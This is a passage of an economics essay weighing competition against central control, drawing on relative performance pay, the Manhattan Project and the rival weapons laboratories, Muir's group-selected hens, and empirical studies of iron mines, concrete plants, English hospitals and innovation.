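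But comparison can also make things worse. If the shared luck has a standard deviation of only 1, judging the bakery alone leaves a variance of 1² + 3² = 10, while judging the difference leaves 18. The comparison removes the small effect of shared luck, such as the weather, but adds the other bakery's private luck, such as a broken oven. With two groups, taking the difference helps only if the shared luck is larger than the private luck. More groups help because their private luck tends to average out. Comparing one bakery with the average of nine others reduces the variance from 18 to 10.

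An owner can do better still by subtracting only part of the other bakery's result. When shared luck is small, the best share to subtract is a tenth, which leaves a variance of 9.9, slightly better than ignoring the other bakery. When shared luck is large, the best share is about 92%, which leaves about 17. In a contest between two groups for a single prize, nobody can make this adjustment, because whoever comes out ahead wins. So a careful owner can make better use of a rival's results than is possible in a race between the two.

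A practical advantage of contests, described by Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen in 1981, is that an employer who pays by rank has to know only who did better, not by how much. If workers care only about their average pay, a suitable gap between the winner's pay and the loser's can produce the same effort as paying for every unit of output. Bad weather doesn't change the ranking, since it affects everyone. But people who compete for rank help each other less, as in Dutcher's teams.

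Farrell (2001), in *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor*, used a numerical example to show that a monopoly may lose a lot of efficiency because it cannot run such a contest between top managers. It has only one chief executive, and nobody else does the same job in the same conditions.

However, a group can be compared with peers that are not its rivals. A health ministry can compare its own hospitals, and a railway its regions, without letting them take patients or passengers from one another. Holmström's model supports this, because competition in it is useful only for what it reveals about shared luck. Comparison alone also raised contributions in Böhm and Rockenbach's experiment.

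However, comparing branches under one owner doesn't reveal mistakes the owner imposes on all of them. If head office orders every branch to install the same bad oven, sales drop everywhere and the differences between branches stay the same. Subtracting one branch's sales from another's removes the effect of the oven just as it removes the effect of the weather, so the owner can compare managers accurately for years without discovering the mistake.

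### A slow test for a fast planner

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern explains why competition might still be needed to catch such mistakes. Gwern accepts Simon's picture and adds that a market can compare offers only after somebody has thought of them, which happens inside organisations that do not run on markets. For example, a cleaning company that wins a contract by bidding does not then hold an auction to decide which cleaner does which floor. Large retailers and technology companies also use computers to solve planning problems with millions of variables, and Gwern sees no sign that they are about to replace this planning with internal markets.

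Gwern therefore describes two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a firm plans, measures its progress and changes its plans quickly. Its measure of progress, such as the number of daily users of its website, may be wrong. In the outer loop, the firm eventually makes enough money to survive or goes bankrupt.

DeepMind deliberately built an AI system to work this way in 2018. The system played capture the flag, a team computer game. Within each match, the players learned from points for actions such as picking up a flag. These points came often enough for the players to learn quickly, but a player could collect plenty of them and still lose the match for its team. So DeepMind trained a population of 30 players and also selected among them by who won matches. It replaced weak players with altered copies of strong ones. The alterations could change how much each kind of point counted,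 so selection favored point values that helped players win.

The outer test gives very little information each time. A company makes millions of decisions, but the test shows only whether it survived, which is one bit of information. Suppose survival depended on just twenty yes-or-no decisions. There would be about a million ways to make them, and each result could at best halve the possibilities. Finding the right combination would take results from twenty companies even if each result were perfectly informative. Real results are much less informative, since a well-run firm may fail because a war has closed its market. One can only expect that, over many firms, good decisions will be more common among the survivors.

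Planners can trace a result back to its cause, so they learn much faster than a business that only waits to see if it goes bankrupt. Gwern gives the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart. One program that models how the cart moves can learn the task in about ten attempts, whereas common methods without such a model may struggle to do so in 10,000.

Such a crude test is worth keeping because people inside the firm can't easily fool it. They can game internal measures, either by choosing a flattering one or by cheating to meet a good one. A manager can raise the number of daily users, for example, by sending everybody annoying reminders. But the firm will still fail if customers and lenders stop giving it money. Even Leon Trotsky wrote, in a passage Gwern quotes, that supply and demand had to check the Soviet plan, because no bureaucracy had the universal mind needed to plan everything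 down to the last button.

People outside the firm can fool the test more easily. A government may rescue a failing company, and a monopoly may survive for decades because its customers have no alternative. Gwern grants that large, successful corporations often survive through inertia or regulations that protect them. Solvency is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, since a factory that poisons a river may be very profitable. In a comment on *Robin Hanson on libertarian thought*, a blog post by the economist Arnold Kling, one reader connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The reader notes that the profit motive inspires fraud as well as production and innovation.

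The test is also slow. A big retailer such as Sears can take decades to fail, and its replacement may be no better, partly because firms can't copy themselves as programs and bacteria can. Leaving new technology aside, Gwern doubts that the average company is much more efficient than one of fifty years ago. On this account, bankruptcy mainly stops organisations from getting steadily worse. That benefit is smaller than many admirers of competition claim, but Leete's nation, under a single management, would have had no substitute for it.

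### The largest systems

The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument about whole societies. Replying to Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* on his own blog, Overcoming Bias, he accepts that people cooperate inside competing groups and says the dispute is about the outermost system. He writes that competition at the largest scales has been "our only robust solution to system rot and suicide". By rot he means roughly that systems adapt less well as they age. He thinks a world government might well rot too, and it would lack the pressure from healthier neighbours that Bostrom described. Such a government might also forbid people to settle distant places because they would be hard to control.

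Alexander fears that competition will destroy everything people value. Hanson replies that competition has shaped life for about four billion years and has not done so yet. He thinks most of the lives it produced were probably worth living. He expects values to keep changing and does not mind much. For example, if our descendants communicated mainly by text, they might lose interest in music and enjoy other arts instead. He would rather accept such changes than gamble on one superintelligent AI to rule everything, since nobody knows how to ensure it would be good or stay good.

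Part of this disagreement is about values, which evidence about competition can't settle. Someone who thinks a future without music would be a terrible loss has more reason to take Alexander's gamble. But Hanson's historical argument relies on our survival, which is a poor guide to how dangerous competition is, because if competition had wiped out intelligent life on Earth, nobody would be here to count the four billion years. His argument about rot also applies to a world of competing nations as well as to a world government, because neither has a rival that could replace it. If the nations destroy each other in a war, no better-organised world will take over.

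Hanson proposes trying new institutions on a small scale and letting others copy the ones that work. This appeals to people on both sides, because a controller could run such trials too. But somebody in power has to allow an experiment that might show they are not needed. Kling quotes Hanson's wish for "healthy competition overall" and observes that the American founders tried to build it into government through elections, separate branches and a federation of states. He thinks American government has become less competitive over the decades because nobody likes to face competition. If so, rivalry needs maintenance just as a controller does, and it isn't obvious who will provide it.

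### What is left of the design-fault view

Discovery and comparison both give a group information it did not have before. A group that was neither lazy nor badly run can therefore improve after a rival arrives, which the design-fault argument had ruled out.

The objection that competition is wasteful still stands. Hayek accepts that discovery by competition takes a lot of resources, and his argument doesn't show that the bakers' leaflets are useful or that Tullock's losing contestants recover what they spent. None of these writers shows how many rivals are enough, either. A second bakery may reveal that people want bread at five in the morning, but a tenth may add little besides more leaflets.

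A controller can also reproduce much of what rivals do, as the town council that owned both bakeries could, but two things are harder to arrange from above. The first is discovery, which sometimes depends on people who can try ideas the controller thinks foolish, with money it does not control. The second is correction of the controller itself, because the outer test corrects only those who can fail it. A ministry that owns every bakery can close the worst ones, but only voters can replace the ministry, and they have to judge it without seeing another ministry at work.

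## The case for competition that is set up and limited from above

A ministry that owns every bakery in the country can let two of them try different opening hours for a year, forbid them to print leaflets, judge them by how much bread they sell, and then give every branch the hours that worked. Supporters of this third position think competition and control can be combined, because a controller can decide who competes, over what, under which rules and when the competition stops. They agree with Hayek that rivals discover things, and with Bellamy that rivals left to themselves spend too much on beating each other.

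### How many teams to pay for

Suppose a discovery is worth 100. Each team that looks for it spends 20 and has a 50% chance of success, independent of the other teams. If several succeed, they share its value equally on average.

| Teams | Chance that at least one succeeds | Total value after all costs | Expected gain per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 75% | 35 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 27.5 | 9.2 |
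| 4 | 93.75% | 13.75 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 96.9% | −3.1 | −0.6 |

A planner would fund two teams, because the second adds 25 to the expected value of the discovery and costs 20, while a third would add only 12.5 for the same cost. But if anyone may enter, a third team will, because it expects to win about 29. Only 12.5 of that is new value, and the rest is taken from the first two teams' expected winnings, an effect called business stealing. A fourth team also enters, expecting to gain 3.4 after costs, but a fifth stays out because it would expect to lose. Together, the four teams produce less than half as much net value as one team working alone.

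So some parallel work is good design, but too much is wasteful, even if every team is equally skilled. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* also attributes the waste to too many firms entering. In its model, competing firms can together produce too much knowledge even when each does less research than would be best for society.

The waste grows with the prize. If the discovery is worth 200, a planner should fund three teams, for a net value of 115. With free entry, nine teams enter and the net value falls to about 20.

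The planner can limit entry without banning anyone. If the discovery is worth 100 but the planner offers a prize of only 60, two teams can each expect to win 22.5, which covers their costs. A third would expect to win only 17.5, which doesn't cover its costs, so it stays out. An entry fee of 10 with the full prize would have the same effect.

A planner with time to spare can do better still by funding the second team only if the first fails. Half the time, this saves the 20 that the second team would cost, which raises the net value from 35 to 45. Running both teams at once is worth the extra money only if a late discovery would be worth less than 60. Scherer made the same objection to Richard Nelson's fighter example, in which an air force builds two prototypes at once. Nelson had partly allowed for it in his 1961 article, where he calculated that three parallel prototypes are cheapest if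 each month of delay costs the air force $1 million. He warned against too quickly condemning separate, competing efforts as waste, and thought that the number of inventors should rise with demand for the invention. The example above supports him on both points, but also shows that the right number of inventors may rise much more slowly than the number who would like to try.

The teams must also be different enough to fail separately. If both use the same method and always succeed or fail together, the second team adds nothing and the net value drops from 30 to 10.

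### Rivals with one paymaster

General Leslie Groves, who directed the American atomic bomb project, had good reason to pay for several methods. In October 1942 he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need, and they said to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who had to be ready for anywhere from ten to a thousand guests.

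*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how this worked out in the Manhattan Project. Until mid-1944 the project's leaders treated their methods as competing alternatives. Two processes competed to enrich uranium, and plutonium was a backup in case both failed. For the bomb itself, the preferred design was a gun that fired one piece of material into another, and the backup was implosion, which used explosives to crush a core from all sides. By that summer neither process had enriched enough uranium for the gun design, and measurements showed that the gun would never work with plutonium, so the project had no working design for a plutonium bomb.

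Groves and Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, solved the problem by ending the race. Within two weeks Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion. He also suggested using a third enrichment process, thermal diffusion, to prepare uranium for the other two. By the spring of 1945 uranium passed through the three processes in sequence. Separate companies would have had to negotiate over whose plant came first and who got the credit. Lenfle concludes that a project like this needs somebody with authority over all of it. He adds that engineers could connect the plants without redesigning them because every process made the same product.

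But the leaders had turned down thermal diffusion at the start. It was available in 1944 only because the physicist Philip Abelson had been developing it separately for the Navy. The leaders had ruled out too many methods, and a team outside their control made up for the mistake.

In 1952 the government gave Los Alamos a permanent rival by opening a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. It instructed Livermore to work on different designs from those at Los Alamos, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Livermore's first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954. In 1956 the physicist Edward Teller, one of the laboratory's founders, promised the Navy a one-megaton warhead small enough for a submarine's missile within five years. The warhead would have to be less than a tenth of the size of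 any earlier weapon of that kind. The Navy deployed it in 1960 (Bartman 2023, *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*).

Los Alamos and Livermore held more than fifty formal design competitions during the Cold War. They also caught each other's mistakes. Livermore spent years on an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb, and scientists at Los Alamos showed that it was infeasible.

Several features of this arrangement limited the damage from rivalry. Nuclear tests gave results that were hard to dispute. A laboratory that lost a competition stayed open, and after a failed test the laboratories shared the results to find the flaw. When the United States stopped testing in 1992, the laboratories could no longer use tests to judge between their designs, and they began to work together more closely. They now review each other's designs every year, but they still write their simulation programs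 separately so that each can check its results against the other's.

Staff at the two laboratories often disliked each other. Los Alamos scientists were gleeful when Livermore's first two tests failed, and in the 1980s a Livermore scientist joked, "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy."

The competition may have done much more harm outside the laboratories than inside them. Sybil Francis, who wrote her thesis, *Warhead politics*, on the two laboratories, thinks their rivalry drove innovation in the arms race at least as much as the rivalry with the Soviet Union did. She presented this to the New York Times as a point in the arrangement's favour, and thinks the arrangement could be a model for other research (Markoff (2011), *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race*). The National Academies committee also counts smaller warheads as a benefit,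 though people living within range of the missiles might have considered them a harm. A design competition can work as its sponsor intends and still leave the world worse off if the sponsor is itself competing with a rival.

The Soviet government had abolished most competition between companies, but it kept several bureaus designing rival military aircraft. The bureaus of Mikoyan and Gurevich, Yakovlev, Lavochkin and Sukhoi offered fighters to the state, which chose the ones its factories would build. This gave the state real alternatives without paying for rival factories or advertising. But it could also badly misjudge the designers. The government closed Sukhoi's bureau in 1949 and let him reopen it in 1953, and the bureau went on to design some of the country's most important combat aircraft.

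### When the rivals are colleagues

Donkor, Anderson and Bhatnagar (2018), in *The Case for Competition*, describe how Samsung sets up contests between its own laboratories. Samsung gives several laboratories the same mission, and the business unit that will use the result picks the best proposal. The winners often receive generous pay. Samsung then puts all the laboratories into one team, where they share their findings. The company used this method for OLED screens, which led to a successful new business unit.

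The last step recovers some of the losers' work, which would otherwise be wasted. But Donkor and colleagues are consultants who recommend internal competition, and they do not say what the losing proposals cost or whether one well-funded laboratory would have done as well. It is also unclear how freely laboratories share their best ideas when they expect to compete again next year.

The management scholar Pfeffer (1999) thinks people in that position often keep their ideas to themselves. Under relative performance evaluation, he argues, a salesman may even sabotage a colleague's work. William Barnett, who studies how competition strengthens firms, similarly warns in an article by Jensen (2019) that departments competing for a budget gather resources regardless of what the whole organisation needs, and that people afraid of looking like failures avoid risks.

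Pfeffer also argues that people tend to do practised tasks better in front of rivals but get worse at learning and thinking of new ideas. If the same is true of whole teams, contests are poorly suited to the kind of research where Nelson recommended parallel work. Livermore seems to be an exception, since Francis found it less conservative than Los Alamos and more willing to take risks. A likely reason is that the government had asked for unusual designs and kept paying after the first ones failed, so a scientist there had less to fear from a failed test than a salesman has from coming last.

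Nobody has good figures for how much damage internal rivalry does. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Competition From the Inside Out* reports that, among more than 150 companies, those that found internal competition harder to manage than external competition had 32% lower revenue growth over five years. But slow growth may cause the infighting, because departments have less new money to share. Pfeffer relies largely on company examples. In one, an executive at Southwest Airlines recalled that staff started fighting among themselves when they had no obvious outside enemy, and stopped when United Airlines launched a competing service.

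Barnett advises organisations to compete with outsiders and collaborate internally. This is sensible for an airline, but a health ministry has no rival ministry. It can only have competition by creating it among its own hospitals, and then what it rewards matters a great deal.

The clothing chain Men's Wearhouse pays its salespeople commission but expects them to help each other. When someone sells about 25% more than the rest of the shop, managers suspect him of taking customers who should have gone to colleagues, and they may eventually fire him. They have noticed that a person can get an excellent record by making everyone else's worse, a problem that poultry breeders took longer to notice in hens.

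### Judging the hen or the cage

Hens in crowded cages peck each other, sometimes to death. To limit this, farmers usually trim the birds' beaks, which is painful, and dim the lights. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began to breed hens that could live together without either measure. He housed each cockerel's daughters together in a cage and bred from all or none of them, depending on how the whole cage did.

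Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports that the share of hens that died within a year fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mostly because average survival rose from 169 days to 348. The hens also laid more often, with the chance of an egg on any given day rising from 52% to 68%.

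Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, explain that a commercial company had bred the aggressive hens in the comparison Muir published, and had measured each one in a cage of its own. The introduction to Prosocial World's interview with Muir, *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), gives a popular but different version, in which he also chose the best layer from each crowded cage until he had bred hens so violent that only three of nine survived.

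Muir had started his own line from the company's birds and had also kept some of the original stock without selecting it. Twenty years later he compared both groups with a new sample of the company's birds. In single cages, the company's hens laid the most eggs. In cages of twelve, with untrimmed beaks and full light, Muir's hens laid the most, and 20% of them had died by the age of 58 weeks, compared with 54% of the unselected hens and 89% of the company's.

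The company measured egg laying and left out attacks, though it had never rewarded a hen for attacking another. If a trait made a hen lay more and also made her dangerous to live with, the company recorded the extra eggs but not the harm to other hens.

Breeders can correct this without judging whole cages. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) compares two populations of birds selected for weight that differed only in who lived with whom. The population caged with relatives gained about ten times as much weight over the generations as the one caged at random, and fewer of its birds died. Relatives share genes, so an aggressive quail caged with its relatives tends to have aggressive cage mates, and the harm they do lowers its own weight.

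In both experiments the birds still competed to become parents, but the breeder changed what helped them win. A manager who pays a bonus to the best shop instead of the best salesman makes a similar change. Unlike hens, employees can change their behaviour as soon as the bonus changes, and they can also learn to cheat.

Making groups compete instead of individuals can also shift the conflict to the groups rather than reduce it. If shops compete for a bonus, the staff of each shop have a reason to help each other and a new reason to mislead other shops. Muir's method worked because one breeder owned all the cages and hens in different cages couldn't reach each other. A pig company bred peaceful pigs in a similar way, but the company's new owners got rid of them because other pigs beat them up when farmers mixed the two. Short, cooperative wheat has the same weakness when it shares a field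 with strong competitors.

### Who writes the rules

Limiting competition from above works only if the controller knows a lot. In the example with a discovery worth 100, a second team is worth its cost only if each team's chance of success is between about 28% and 72%. Below that range the second team will probably fail too, and above it the first will probably succeed alone. Research funders can rarely estimate a new idea's chances that precisely. Groves's scientists were far less certain than that about how much plutonium a bomb would need.

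A knowledgeable controller can still choose the wrong measure. The poultry company's breeders were experts who decided which birds would mate, and they did not want to produce violent hens. The company put each hen in its own cage because the best statistical method of the time needed individual records, and nobody can tell which hen laid which egg in a shared cage.

Other people will want to influence the rules for their own benefit. Livermore exists partly because Teller campaigned for it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, turned him down, so he went to a congressional committee and the Department of Defense, and won so many allies that the Commission gave in. He may well have been right. But a company could campaign in the same way for a competition designed to suit its own product, and officials would find it hard to tell a self-serving campaign from a well-founded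 one. The money the company spent campaigning would be the kind of waste that Tullock described.

Even an honest controller may have to protect a weak competitor. Sandia, the laboratory that makes the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, sometimes moved work from New Mexico to its California branch because the branch had too little to keep its designers in practice. This makes sense if a second set of designers is worth having. But an official who wanted to help a failing supplier could give the same reason. The ministry can also end a trial early when the results are about to show that its own plan was a mistake.

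In Muir's account, competition that nobody had set up played a large part in how the poultry industry learned its lesson. He says the company whose birds he had tested was outraged by his results, refused to change its methods and did not flourish. Another company had been judging whole families in shared cages, mostly because it was copying maize breeders, who compare rows of plants rather than single plants. It became the largest in the American egg business. Muir was defending his own method when he told this story, but he did not claim that the winning company had understood it. He says the company was about to switch to single cages when he warned it not to.

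## What happens to firms, hospitals and teams when rivals appear

An industry's average performance can rise after a rival appears because existing firms improve or because the worst ones close. Either result suggests that competition works, but an owner or manager might have achieved the same thing without a rival. Economists have studied which of these changes occurs, and whether it requires a rival, in mines, concrete plants, hospitals and orchards, where output is easier to count than in most offices.

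### Whether firms improve or weak ones close

For nearly a century, the iron mines around the Great Lakes had no foreign competitors in selling to the region's steelmakers. Iron ore is heavy and cheap, so shipping costs kept foreign ore out. In 1994 it cost $6.50 to ship a ton from Brazil to Europe and $24.35 to ship it to Chicago. But steel production in Europe and North America fell sharply in the early 1980s, ore prices in Europe fell with it, and Brazilian producers began to offer their ore in Chicago. Brazilian ore would have cost over 20% more there than local ore in 1978, but over 20% less a few years later.

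Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, studied how the American and Canadian mines reacted. Their output per hour of work hardly changed in the 1970s but doubled within a few years of the crisis. The Canadian mines also got up to 60% more ore from the same amount of fuel and other materials. By the end of the decade, the local mines were competitive again and the threat from Brazil had receded.

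Improvement inside the mines accounted for at least 73% of this gain and closures for at most 7%, whichever year Schmitz compared with 1980. The rest came from working hours shifting between mines. He could separate these effects because he had figures for each of the eight Minnesota mines that made iron pellets.

The mines bought little new equipment during the crisis, and the average skill of the workforce barely changed. Schmitz attributes most of the gain to new work rules. Union contracts had divided repair work into nearly 30 jobs and barred machine operators from even the simplest repairs, such as changing a fuse or a wiper blade. A broken machine stood idle until someone with the right job title arrived, while furnaces elsewhere in the mine kept burning fuel. After the crisis, operators did many of these repairs themselves. At the largest Minnesota mine, the repair staff's share of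 working hours fell from just over half to about 28%.

A dramatic case like this may be unusual, so evidence from an industry in ordinary times is useful. Ready-mix concrete starts to harden in the truck, so each plant can serve only nearby building sites. The United States therefore has hundreds of separate concrete markets, some with much more competition than others. *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* (Backus, 2020) compared these markets using about 7,400 census records of plants from 1982, 1987 and 1992. The census measured output in cubic yards as well as dollars, so a plant could not look productive just because it charged high prices.

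A simple comparison would still mislead, because a very good plant may deter competitors. Backus therefore relied on differences in demand. Places that issue more building permits and spend more on roads have room for more concrete plants, for reasons that have little to do with how well any one plant is run. A market may also look productive only because its worst plants have closed, so he modelled each plant's decision to close and used the model to correct for the missing plants.

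Backus estimated that plants in a market with about 85% more plants per square mile than a typical one get about 4% more concrete from the same inputs. Of this 3.98% gain, 3.39 percentage points come from better performance within plants, 0.34 from the closure of weak plants, and 0.25 from better plants having a larger share of the market. About a third of all plants disappear between one five-year census and the next, but Backus found no sign that crowded markets were noticeably better at eliminating weak plants than less crowded ones.

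Nearly all of this evidence compares different places, which is its main weakness. When Backus followed the same plants over time, his estimate was similar in size but so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero. Trucks may also drive shorter distances in a crowded market, which would make a plant look efficient even if nobody tried harder. Backus checked for this and found no support for it, but he could not rule it out with his data.

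Public hospitals provide a third test, because they seldom close for lack of customers. In England the government decides which ones stay open, and politics influences its decisions. Bloom, Propper and colleagues (2015) used this influence in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality*. Closing a hospital loses votes, so a government avoids doing it in marginal constituencies, where it expects a close race. In 2001, for example, voters in Wyre Forest replaced a junior minister with a retired doctor who had campaigned against cuts at the hospital in Kidderminster.

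Areas with many close races have therefore kept more hospitals than areas where one party always wins, for reasons unrelated to how well the hospitals are run. This gives researchers something close to an experiment. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a well-run hospital had no rivals because the government had closed its weaker neighbour. Bloom and colleagues scored hospitals' management by interviewing managers and senior clinicians. One additional rival nearby raised the score by about 0.4 standard deviations and reduced deaths after emergency heart attacks by about a tenth. Heart attacks are a good measure because an ambulance usually takes the patient to a nearby hospital, so a hospital can't easily improve its figures by attracting healthier patients.

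A government might also give politically marginal areas more money or attention, which could improve their hospitals whether or not they had rivals. The researchers found no similar advantage in those areas' schools, where politicians have as much reason to please voters. An area with several hospitals may still attract better managers because it offers them a choice of employers. The estimated benefits also do not account for the cost of keeping an additional hospital open.

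So in all three industries, most of the improvement seems to have happened inside existing organisations. This counts against the argument that competition works mainly by selection, at least over a few years. It also makes the design-fault view more plausible, since an organisation that can improve when a rival appears might be able to improve without one.

### Whether it took a rival

At least one iron mine, Robe River in Australia, became much more productive at a time when Australian mines were not in crisis. In July 1986, its new owners, who had replaced the senior managers, announced an end to restrictive work rules. The union and the regional government resisted, and the mine shut for some periods, but the new managers won on most points within a few months. Over the next five years, production rose by about 75% and output per hour tripled, whereas output per hour had only doubled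 at the American mines under threat of closure.

At Robe River, a determined owner could remove this kind of slack without pressure from a rival. But Schmitz adds that no other Australian mine did the same for many years. The other owners presumably wanted more profit too and could see what had happened at Robe River, but they were reluctant to disturb a comfortable arrangement, as Mill would have recognised.

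It is still odd that owners and workers put up with rules that wasted so much money. George Stigler's argument that workers who take things easy are producing leisure would explain idle workers, but not why the rules also left machines idle. Schmitz suggests that the people involved may have been unable to agree on how to divide the gains, or may not have trusted each other to keep an agreement. He also suggests that the local towns, which already taxed every ton of ore, might have raised the tax. *Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss, 2013) models the case, starting from an industry in which owners and unions divided the surplus profits until Brazilian competition arrived.

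On this account, people at the mines already knew which rules were wasteful. Competition mattered because it left so little surplus to fight over that changing the rules became the only way to keep the jobs. In principle, someone could have imposed better rules without competition, but nobody had the necessary authority over the owners, the union and the towns.

The mines had also competed with each other before 1980, with little effect. Inland Steel opened a new Minnesota mine in the late 1970s, but it had no reason to be cheaper than its neighbours because it worked under essentially the same union contract and paid the same taxes. The Brazilian mines could put pressure on the Minnesota ones because they were outside these arrangements. So the number of competitors may be a poor guide to competitive pressure if they all depend on the same suppliers, contracts or beliefs.

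The pressure may also have to be severe. American steelmakers also had a bad decade and adopted far more new technology than the mines did, but their output per hour rose by only 63% between 1980 and 1988, compared with 103% in iron ore. Schmitz thinks the gain was smaller because nobody doubted that some of the steel industry would survive. The large freight railways kept most of their old work rules throughout the decade, even after deregulation exposed them to more competition.

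The danger of closure may have mattered more than the rival itself. The fall in steel production that sent Brazilian ore to Chicago also cut demand for Minnesota ore, so the mines might have had to change how they worked even if Brazil had had no ore to sell. In *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*, Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez use the fact that steel production fell by about a third around the Atlantic but very little around the Pacific. Productivity surged in the national industries that came under heavy pressure and changed little in those that did not, including Australia's and Brazil's. This makes it unlikely that some new technology was responsible everywhere. But the comparison can't separate the effect of a new competitor from that of a slump, because the threatened mines faced both at once.

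The improvement also hurt many people. At one point a quarter of Minnesota's mines were idle. The largest mine returned to its earlier output with half as many workers, and those who stayed took large wage cuts. These cuts moved money from workers to owners and customers, so they should not count as an efficiency gain. The extra ore per hour was a real gain if the people who lost their jobs found useful work elsewhere, but Schmitz's figures cover only the mines and don't show whether they did.

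It is harder to argue that better supervision would have done as well as competition in the English hospitals, because the government was already supervising them closely. From 2001 it published a star rating for every hospital, and chief executives could lose their jobs over a bad one. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, found that this regime cut long waits compared with Scotland, which did not adopt it. But every English hospital was rated, whether or not it had a rival nearby, so the better management that Bloom and colleagues found near rivals seems to have been in addition to any improvement from the ratings.

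Whether English hospitals did better or worse with rivals also depended on what the government let them compete over, much as Muir's hens did better or worse depending on what the breeder rewarded. When Bloom and colleagues did their survey, hospitals received a fixed price per treatment, so they could attract patients only by being better or closer. In the 1990s, hospitals had competed for contracts partly on price. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that competition in those years shortened waiting times but was associated with more deaths after heart attacks. Buyers could easily see prices and waiting times but knew much less about death rates.

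*Constructive Intergroup Competition as a Solution to the Free Rider Problem* (Erev, Bornstein and Galili, 1993) directly compares the effect of a rival with that of a better pay rule. The researchers paid groups of four to pick oranges in a grove under three pay schemes. Groups picked about 30% less when members shared the earnings equally than when each was paid for their own oranges, because each person could rely on the others. The loss disappeared when the researchers split the four into two pairs and gave a bonus to the pair that picked more.

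Competing against a rival pair worked about as well as individual pay. An orchard can therefore avoid competition by paying each picker separately, as long as it is easy to tell who picked which oranges. In a surgical team or a group of engineers, each member's share of the work is often hard to measure, so comparing whole teams may be the best available rule. The experiment was small and short, so it is weak evidence about whether pickers would keep up the pace or sabotage each other over a whole season.

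### Close rivals and distant ones

Most of the gains in digging ore, mixing concrete and picking oranges came from doing familiar tasks with less waste. Competition may affect innovation differently. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), the best-known study of this question, covers 311 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. The researchers measured innovation by the number of patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. They measured competition by profit margins, because firms under heavy competition cannot charge much more than their costs.

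The researchers found that patenting followed an inverted U as competition increased. Industries with high profit margins produced few patents. Patenting rose as margins narrowed, peaked when they were around 5%, close to the middle of the sample, and then declined. Because a successful invention can itself raise a firm's margin, the researchers also looked at changes in competition that the firms had not caused, including privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market, and interventions by the British competition authority. The curve kept much the same shape when they used these changes.

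Their explanation depends on how close the rivals are in technology. In a hypothetical industry of two firms, if one has better technology, it earns 100 a year and the other earns nothing. If their technology is equal, each earns 50 when they quietly avoid undercutting each other and nothing when they compete fiercely.

A firm that is level with its rival gains 50 by getting ahead in the cosy industry and 100 in the fierce one. More competition therefore gives it a stronger reason to innovate, because an invention lets it escape the rival. But more competition discourages a firm that has fallen behind, because catching up would immediately bring it 50 in the cosy industry and nothing in the fierce one, where it could only hope to take the lead later.

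The curve bends because competition also affects how often firms are level. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to pull ahead, so they tend to stay level, which is when more competition helps. When competition is strong, one firm soon gets ahead and the other has little reason to catch up, so one firm is usually behind and more competition makes things worse.

Depending on how easily laggards can copy leaders, the model can predict an inverted U, or that more competition always increases innovation, or that it always reduces it. Because the theory can fit any of these patterns, its other predictions matter more as tests of it. Aghion and colleagues tested two of these and found support for both. The technological gap between firms was wider in more competitive industries, and the inverted U was steeper in industries whose firms were technologically close.

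Later studies disagree about the inverted U. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that among American manufacturing firms, more competition went with slightly fewer patents. Correa and Ornaghi also studied American manufacturing and found the opposite for both patents and productivity. A Japanese study with the same main title, covering 1964 to 2006, found an inverted U when it treated all decades and industries alike, but the result was fragile when the relationship could vary by decade and industry.

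The statistician Andrew Gelman also raised doubts about the analysis of the original British data in a blog post, *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025). The researchers had relied heavily on a quadratic, a curve that always rises and then falls, or the reverse. Fitting one to a relationship that rises and then levels off may show a decline that isn't there. One of his readers pointed out that the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 100 never stop rising, but a quadratic fitted to them peaks at about 82 and then falls.

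Gelman then obtained the data and tried a curve that could rise and level off without falling. The result, reported in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), went against his earlier suspicion. His model gave a probability of over 99% that patenting first rises with competition and then falls. However, this figure depends on the assumption that the curve has the same shape in every industry, and some industries had little data. He also still doubts that patents are a good measure of innovation, or that profit margins are a good measure of competition. A thin margin may be due to fierce rivals or just a bad year.

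The distinction between close and distant rivals therefore seems more useful than the curve itself. Nobody could use these results to decide whether an industry needs four firms or six. But the mechanism predicts that the same competition will spur those who have a chance of winning and discourage those who don't, and researchers can test that without counting patents.

In *Team Incentives*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2013) found this pattern among fruit pickers on a British farm. The workers chose their own teams, and each team's pay depended on how much it picked. The researchers first told the teams how they ranked against each other, and later added a cash prize for the best. The rankings alone reduced average productivity by 14%, and only the weaker teams got worse. The prize raised average productivity by 24%, and only the stronger teams improved.

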